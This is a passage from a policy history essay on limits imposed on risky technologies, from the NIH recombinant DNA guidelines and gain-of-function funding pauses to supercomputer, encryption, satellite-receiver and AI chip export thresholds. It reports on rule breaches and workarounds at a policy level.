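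Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but private companies were free to ignore them. In 1977 a federal committee recommended a law to close this gap. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. The bills' supporters lost momentum as scientists became more confident that accidents were unlikely, and the first successes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against a law, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology.

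Some cities and states did act. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

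### Known breaches and their penalties

While Cambridge was deciding, scientists at UCSF were breaking the rules. Several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene by inserting it into bacteria that would copy it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher, wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but nobody was allowed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. Ullrich heard about the approval in two telephone calls and apparently thought it was enough.

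Cook-Deegan considers the breach inadvertent at first. But Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid, and on 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had spoken to an NIH official. The team then repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced its success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

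The breach became public in September, when the journal *Science* reported it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were suspicious of how quickly the San Francisco team had finished, since a group at Harvard was taking considerably longer. The Senate held hearings, and the university and NIH investigated, but neither institution took further action. In a later patent case, a federal judge relied on facts that both investigations had missed, but the university appealed.

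The forbidden plasmid, pBR322, turned out to be safer than the permitted one that replaced it. NIH certified pBR322 that July, after tests at the University of Washington. Ullrich had used it before those tests were finished, so the breach was less trivial than the results make it look.

Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who had openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary, suffered more, though he had not committed a breach. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules and that NIH and Harvard were partly to blame for the missing paperwork, but his grants for recombinant DNA work were nevertheless on hold for five months.

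In 1980 Samuel Ian Kennedy, of the University of California, San Diego, admitted accidentally cloning a virus that the guidelines did not allow. AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reports that the university suspended him for one day, but this came after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory, and the suspension ended once the building was secure. The Science News headline *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (October 1980) probably refers to Kennedy. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the guidelines and leaves this case out, so there may well have been other violations.

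In the most serious case, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in July 1980 to treat two young women with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by giving them cells exposed to recombinant DNA. He had told both women and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. The day after he finished, his university's ethics board rejected the experiment. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. Cook-Deegan thinks that breaking the rules on human subjects was a much worse offence than breaking those on recombinant DNA.

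A journalist exposed the San Francisco case, and rumours among other researchers led NIH and the *Los Angeles Times* to the Los Angeles case. Local committees uncovered neither. Scientists competed closely enough to notice when a rival moved suspiciously fast, so their rivalry became a second, unplanned form of monitoring.

### Why NIH eased the rules

NIH's revised guidelines of December 1978 reduced the containment required for most experiments and exempted some of the safest. They also let anyone propose further changes, and NIH then revised the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed the physical precautions for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. Many scientists using the strain no longer had to notify NIH, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By August 1982 NIH had exempted many more experiments.

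The main scientific reason for easing the restrictions was that the *E. coli* strain K-12 looked increasingly safe. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some of the evidence predated the 1976 guidelines, including a test in which a dose of about 100 billion particles of lambda, a virus used to carry genes into *E. coli*, left no detectable virus in the faeces. Fredrickson notes that the scientists at Asilomar had heard some of the evidence on K-12 but had too little time to think it through.

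Recombinant DNA experiments also supplied evidence for easing the restrictions. They showed that the genes of animals and plants contain extra stretches that interrupt the instructions for making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so an animal gene copied straight into *E. coli* often will not produce a working protein. Biologists at Asilomar did not know about this obstacle when they worried that such genes might make toxins inside bacteria.

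NIH also paid for experiments to assess the risks, and Talbot says these partly supported the changes. But NIH did not propose a formal programme of such research until April 1979, four months after the first major easing, so the 1978 revision was based more on expert workshops and earlier studies. The Falmouth conclusion applied only to K-12, and NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases before it changed the rules.

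Companies also wanted looser rules because they hoped to make medicines in bacteria, and 10-litre vessels could not supply a large market. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) calls insulin the technology's first commercial health product and describes the steps its makers took to win acceptance for large-scale work. The makers had started before there were any federal guidelines for such work.

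By 1978 the 10-litre cap had become a threshold above which certain experiments needed the NIH director's approval. Companies did not legally need that approval, but several asked for it anyway. NIH allowed large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone, interferon and the hormone somatostatin. In January 1980 it added a formal scheme for voluntary compliance, which protected trade secrets, and in April it recommended precautions for large-scale work. *Appendix K*, in a later version of the guidelines, keeps the 10-litre threshold, but exceeding it only triggers containment rules.

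### Evidence or self-interest?

The record since 1975 supports the decision to ease the rules. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. At first, the precautions could have explained the lack of harm. But by 1983 NIH had been relaxing them for more than four years, which would have made any serious danger more likely to be noticed.

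Critics thought the scientists were too involved in the work to judge it. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, handed out a letter at Asilomar arguing that their profession could not regulate this research wisely on its own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger role. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. NIH's advisory committee began with only scientists. It added two outsiders in 1976, and the 1978 revision of the NIH guidelines required at least six of the 25 members to have knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

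The scientists clearly protected their interests by fighting legislation, and Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the San Francisco breach had become known in the spring of 1977. But self-interest does not explain why they called for a moratorium, or why NIH then made the rules stricter than the scientists had proposed. The Cambridge board is also good evidence against the critics, because its members had no stake in the research and came to nearly the same conclusion as NIH, though they depended on experts to tell them how large the risks were.

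Some writing around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 gave more weight to commerce, which by the late 1970s was drawing attention away from safety. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* notes that the conference was designed with academic research in mind, and that standards for industrial products came later. People still propose similar conferences for new hazards, and Asilomar is a precedent for later pauses on work with dangerous viruses and for the proposed halt on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

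Cook-Deegan suspects that biologists would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or harder to change. The first major easing came just two and a half years after NIH issued the guidelines, while many of the scientists who had accepted the limits were still racing to clone their first genes.

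## What did the pauses in gain-of-function research achieve?

The recombinant DNA guidelines sorted experiments largely by the source of the DNA, which a committee could check before work began. Gain-of-function research is harder to sort because the danger depends on the result. Scientists alter a virus or other microbe in ways that may make it more harmful or help it spread, and they often can't be sure beforehand whether they will. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

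### A definition that kept changing

In 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped experiments that could help H5N1, a dangerous bird flu, spread between mammals, and they resumed in 2013. That moratorium concerned one virus and a small field, so it was fairly clear whose work had to stop. The US government's later restrictions covered more of biology, and their wording changed each time.

| Year | Work covered | Restriction |
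|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route | No new federal funding |
| 2017 | Work reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" | Review before a funding decision |
| 2025 | Work that makes any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible | Funding ended in some foreign countries and suspended elsewhere |
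| 2026 | Work on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or seriously risks one of seven outcomes, and could do significant harm to society | No federal funding |

The White House announced the 2014 pause on 17 October. It lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, adopted the review framework that replaced it. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) gives the terms of both the pause and the framework.

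A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Meanwhile, NIH began ending or suspending grants under the 2025 definition, quoted in the University of Maine's guidance to researchers. In September 2025, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

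In that policy, the United States Government (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and re-creating one that has died out. An experiment counts as "potential" gain-of-function research if experts would expect such an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

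The government will refuse to fund the work only if the experiment is also capable of "significant negative societal consequences", which could include lost trade in a farm commodity. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh these consequences against any contribution to new medicines or vaccines. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the policy prohibits an experiment even if they agree on what it would do to a virus.

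ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" that replaces "complex and subjective" ones. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The policy's wording supports his view. The 2014 list of three kinds of virus was easier to apply, but it would have missed a dangerous experiment on any other microbe.

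### A cap of tenfold growth

The clearest numerical cap in this history was a condition on a single grant. In 2014 NIH began funding research on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked to prevent pandemics. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China carried out some of the experiments.

In May 2016 NIH staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and suspected the work fell under the pause. EcoHealth planned to make chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different viruses. It replied that these were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered to stop and tell NIH if one grew better than its parent by more than a specified amount, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells.

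NIH agreed in July that the pause did not apply, and turned part of the offer into a rule. If a chimera's growth exceeded its parent virus's by more than "1 log", a factor of ten, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data.

The people the cap would bind were therefore the ones who first suggested it. NIH chose a limit of one log, or a tenfold increase, because reviewers already treated an increase of that size as a reason to re-examine an experiment, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

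Growth was an incomplete proxy for danger, because a virus might become better at infecting people without growing ten times as well. NIH's condition also left out the test in human airway cells that EcoHealth had offered.

NIH also handled the condition carelessly. It accidentally omitted the wording from the notice for the grant's fourth year. The fifth-year version, issued in June 2018, compared new viruses with "wild type strains" instead of the parent strain. It required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately, but no longer explicitly required the experiments to stop.

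### The late report and EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. NIH concluded that one experiment had passed the one-log limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. The Intercept (2023) reported that one chimera had also made mice sicker than a natural bat virus did. NIH and prominent scientists said these experiments could not have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, because the viruses were too distantly related to the one responsible.

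The auditors also blamed NIH. Its rules required staff to ask for a missing report within 30 days, but they did not ask for this one until July 2021. The auditors found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give "immediate" notice.

EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the report in July 2019, and that NIH had not answered its questions. It also said that it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH had not objected.

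EcoHealth also argued that the experiment had not measured viral growth, because the Wuhan scientists had counted copies of the virus's genome rather than viruses able to infect cells. Such counts include material from dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, which used only a few mice.

EcoHealth's claim that it was locked out of the system is hard to believe. NIH's computer records showed that EcoHealth had opened the system on 72 days over two years and had never been locked out in that period. The decision by HHS (2025) to bar EcoHealth from federal funding also cites a 2021 email in which EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave a different explanation. He wrote that NIH had renewed the grant, so "we assumed we didn't need to" file the report.

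EcoHealth had a better argument about growth, because the condition did not say how to measure it. Iraq and the UN inspectors similarly disputed how heavily to load a missile before measuring its range. But the condition was meant to give NIH an early warning, and EcoHealth could have reported the result while arguing that it was harmless. Democrats on the congressional subcommittee that investigated the pandemic called its inquiries partisan, but they still found that the results in both annual reports arguably exceeded the limit.

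NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments. In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks, which might have settled the question. EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute and received no reply. It blamed political tension between the United States and China, and pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute 18 months earlier.

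If EcoHealth was right about the date, the experiment took place in the year NIH left the condition out of its notice. HHS maintains that the condition still applied.

HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 barred it for five years, counted from the suspension. Such bans normally last no more than three years. EcoHealth had just dismissed Daszak and promised to do no more work on recombinant viruses, but the HHS official in charge thought these changes had come too late to be genuine.

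The final decision came more than five years after the report was due. HHS punished EcoHealth for poor supervision, missing records and misleading statements, not for making the virus. The 2026 policy is clearer about reporting. Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify their funder within 24 hours.

### The limits of acting through grants

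Since 2014, the US restrictions have worked mainly through federal funding. The funding pause did not cover research that companies, foundations or foreign governments paid for. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new law.

The policy does reach some private work through federal grants. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must assess all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report the risky projects each year. The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, though it warned that not doing so could count against them if they later applied for funds. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the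 government's list of concerns.

The government can also refuse to fund work abroad, but it may then lose some influence over that work. EcoHealth's staff met Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, and visited the city every year. The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the pandemic began. The loss of American money may have contributed, although the political quarrel over the origin of Covid-19 could have ended cooperation anyway.

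Another weakness was that funders relied on scientists' own descriptions of their projects. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover EcoHealth's chimeras based on information from EcoHealth. Under the 2017 framework, NIH told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which projects needed a closer look, but staff sent none of the three EcoHealth grants in the audit to HHS for review.

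In one of those cases, staff noticed a possible problem on 30 April 2020, asked EcoHealth about it the next day, and decided within a week that no review was needed, though they added a condition that work must stop if certain results appeared. The auditors did not judge whether NIH's scientific decisions were correct, and the record does not show that EcoHealth disguised this project. But a scientist who wanted to avoid the rules could have described an experiment as unlikely to produce a dangerous virus, and might never have faced an independent review.

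The 2026 policy is meant to make this harder. Scientists must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, and an independent board must review potential cases before an agency can fund them. The board may also check up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. Scientists and institutions that make false statements can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

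### Did the restrictions stop useful research?

Many microbiologists think the restrictions prevent work that would help in an outbreak. They have long argued that gain-of-function studies reveal how pathogens evolve and guide vaccine development (Infection Control Today, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that ending the research would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead.

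The projects that the government suspended in 2025 are the best evidence for this complaint. Huxiu counts 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the new policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

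Supporters of the restrictions reply that some experiments are too dangerous to be justified by anything scientists might learn from them. They can also point out that the policy allows the development of essential medicines and vaccines. In a public health emergency, or when national security requires it, agencies can ask the independent board for a decision within 30 days.

The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that the government defined the restricted research too broadly, but they do not show that the most dangerous experiments are necessary for making vaccines. A narrower definition could have spared much of the tuberculosis work and still stopped attempts to make a flu virus more transmissible. The benefit of the restrictions is harder to measure, because nobody knows whether any of the suspended projects would have led to an accident.

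Federal agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page, current in September, kept all the flagged projects on hold until NIH set its own requirements. NIH also plans to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

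### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but organisms generally use only one. Mirror life would consist of microbes built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror microbe, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one. As at Asilomar, scientists called for restraint before any harm had occurred, but this time they did so before anyone could do the work.

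The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". The drafters probably had to name mirror organisms because these would be new forms of life, not enhanced versions of existing ones. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against such research, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it.

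A halt on mirror life should be easier to define than one on gain-of-function research, because a reviewer can usually tell whether a project aims to build a mirror organism without predicting how harmful the result would be. Scientists would also give up less, since no laboratory has to abandon an organism it already has. It is harder to decide how early in the research to stop. The footnote omits work on individual mirror-image molecules, which might be useful in medicine but could also bring scientists closer to making a whole organism.

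## What happens when the cap is a number for computing power?

Limits on computer exports are simpler to apply than reviews of virus experiments, because anyone can calculate a machine's peak speed from its specifications, while reviewers have to predict how dangerous an experiment's result will be. But computers improve so fast that a threshold covering only the world's best machines soon covers ordinary ones too. The United States had this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s and again with AI chips after 2022. Two other imposed caps are the US limit on the strength of exported encryption, which lasted until 2000, and the limits on speed and height that makers of satellite navigation receivers still build into their products.

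### Supercomputers and a moving threshold

Fast computers can simulate nuclear explosions and help engineers design weapons. To keep them out of foreign weapons programmes, the US government required a licence to export computers above a set speed, and officials could refuse it.

The measure was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In a simplified version of the formula, an exporter multiplied each processor's peak rate by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the length in bits of the numbers the processor worked on. This counted 64-bit calculations in full and 32-bit ones as two-thirds. If several processors shared memory, each one after the first counted for three-quarters. A machine with four processors sharing memory, each performing a billion 64-bit operations per second, was therefore rated at 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

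| Announced | Level in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| October 1995 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Exports to countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | The same countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (12,500 for military buyers) | The same countries |
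| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

From 1995 to 2002 the civilian threshold doubled about every 16 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. Even so, the rules often lagged behind the technology. A 1997 law made exporters notify the government before selling these countries any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. Congress also imposed a waiting period on changes, which delayed part of the August 2000 increase, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). In 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, passed the 2,000 level, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

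### When a threshold makes sense

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, proposed a test for these thresholds. Some computers are too widespread to control because they are small, cheap and sold by dealers in many countries. Under the test, a threshold makes sense only if it is above the speed of the best of these machines and below the lowest speed that a dangerous use needs. A threshold below that range burdens ordinary trade without stopping a determined buyer, while one above it lets a weapons programme buy what it needs legally.

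Once computers whose export can't be controlled are fast enough for a dangerous use, no threshold can prevent that use. In 1998 the GAO, Congress's audit office, summarised figures from a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. They thought it would be too expensive to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and that trying would damage the credibility of export controls. They found important national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. If uncontrollable computers doubled in speed every 16 months, they would go from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in about eight months.

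A cap on computing power loses its effect gradually because different uses need different speeds. Officials could raise the threshold for years and still restrict computers fast enough for the most demanding uses, but each increase freed computers fast enough for some of the others.

Both speeds were open to dispute. GAO objected that the study had little evidence that machines of 7,000 MTOPS were beyond control, and had not examined what countries such as China could do with them. The record of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing includes GAO's exchange with the researchers. GAO had a point, because whether a machine can be controlled depends partly on how much a government will spend on enforcement.

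It was also hard to settle how fast a computer a weapons programme needs. In its chapter on high-performance computers, a Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives judged that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work. It thought that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help, but that designing a warhead did not require them. By that estimate, a cap could no longer keep all useful machines out of reach, since even those more than three times as fast as 2,000 MTOPS were too widespread to control. The committee still wanted better checks on how China used the computers it bought.

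Because the threshold was lower for military buyers, exporters also had to know who the buyer was. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) discussed how controllable these machines were. One co-author headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Within three years, an IBM subsidiary had sold computers to that laboratory without a licence. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million.

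GAO concluded in December 2000 that controlling computers one at a time had become ineffective because buyers could link many legal machines into a cluster. Industry also complained about the measure itself, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). MTOPS added up what the processors could do in theory and was a poor guide to how well a machine would handle a real problem.

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance":

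APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + ... + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate for 64-bit calculations, in trillions per second, and W is a weight. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The new threshold of 0.75 allowed 2.5 trillion calculations per second from ordinary processors but only about 0.8 trillion from vector processors. This focused the controls on machines that few companies made and that a government still had some chance of tracking.

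### Encryption keys and software that outlived its cap

An attacker with no better method must try encryption keys one at a time. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find. From 1992 the US government gave quick export approval to mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, while American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys. The export limit was meant to keep foreign messages readable by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government.

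Other people could soon read these messages too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government had just begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys by companies that promised to build systems for recovering their customers' keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998, months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

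Some companies looked for a way to satisfy both their customers and the NSA. Lotus gave the export version of its Notes software a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them. The agency had to find only the other 40 bits to break a message, while any other attacker had to find all 64. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters of strong encryption published the source code of the program PGP on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

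The US cap on key length in exported encryption did not apply to foreign companies. By 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The cap had become indefensible by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test, because foreign buyers could get stronger products elsewhere. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review. The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and advises caution about using encryption policy as a model for AI.

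The weak export methods stayed in web software long after 2000, because servers kept them in order to work with old browsers. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website first agree on an encryption method. The export versions had limited the public keys used at this stage to 512 bits. (Public keys need to be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally strong.)

Researchers announced an attack called FREAK in March 2015. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message into a request for an export-strength key. If the website still supported such keys, it sent one, and a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break that key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing and then impersonate the website. More than a third of secure websites with trusted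 certificates still supported these keys, including the NSA's own public site.

Logjam followed in May. It used a similar trick against another way of agreeing on keys, but the flaw was in the protocol, so the attack also worked against browsers without the bug. David Adrian and colleagues, who discovered it, found that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, they could break into a connection in about a minute. The cap was still putting people at risk, including Americans, 15 years after it ended.

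### Limits inside satellite receivers

Makers of civilian satellite navigation receivers build a cap into the device. Receivers traditionally stop reporting a position above about 18 kilometres (60,000 feet) or 515 metres per second (1,000 knots), limits that come from Cold War export rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime now controls exports of airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second.

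Speed separates aircraft from ballistic missiles well. If air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored, a missile's maximum range is

R = v²/g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 600 metres per second the range is about 37 kilometres. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres needs about 1,700 metres per second, while an airliner cruises at about 250. Nearly all civilian users can therefore own a capped receiver without noticing the cap, and no inspector has to visit them.

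The main legitimate users affected are people who launch balloons and small satellites. A balloon can rise to 30 kilometres but drifts slowly. Some receivers shut off only when they are both too high and too fast, but others shut off when they pass either limit, so balloonists have to check before they buy. Satellites travel at more than seven kilometres per second, so their builders need special receivers and often an export licence.

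A skilled engineer can get round the cap by writing receiver software without it, because the civilian signals are public. As with South Korea's cruise missiles, the cap also leaves out slow weapons that can travel a long way. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, for example, fly at about 50 metres per second and can use ordinary satellite navigation.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

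In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, saying the chips were critical to developing advanced weapons. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, because it performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

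Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a slower link to other chips. Slowing the link was enough because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. Nvidia did the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* says the A800 series had a fraction of the A100's power, although only the link was slower. It also reports that Intel released a scaled-down version of its Gaudi 2 chip.

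| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal until late 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then licensed |
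| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Considered case by case since January 2026 |

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on link speed, so that a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, BIS also restricted chips that scored 1,600 or more if they had a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Less strict controls began at 2,400 for some chips and at lower scores for denser ones. In the same round, BIS restricted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

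Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400, and its chip area was large enough to keep it below the density limits. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing score, but its memory was faster. Training a large model depends heavily on processing, while running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which the 2023 rule did not cap.

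The new limits also covered chips not designed mainly for AI, much as the supercomputer thresholds had covered desktop computers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that three of Tachyum's general-purpose processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence. Thirteen Intel data-centre processors seemed to fall under the less strict controls.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Companies that could not buy the best chips legally could smuggle them, often through resellers in other Asian countries. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is around a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts,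 including its share of power for the server and cooling. Both are estimates of a hidden trade, and the second may include chips that entered in other ways.

Renting restricted chips was easier than acquiring them. A Chinese company could, for example, remotely use chips in a Malaysian data centre. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical exports.

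### The rules since 2025

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended chip licensing to most of the world and used a training-compute threshold to control the export of some AI models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

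Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and agreed in July to grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, lets officials consider an export license application individually if the chip scores below 21,000 for computing power and its memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, the default was to refuse. The new limit seems to have been based on existing products, as the tonnage limits in the naval treaties were. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, scores about 20,900.

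The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so officials need not rely on the manufacturer's figures. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Few had arrived by August, when Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, with American approval to buy up to 100,000 each.

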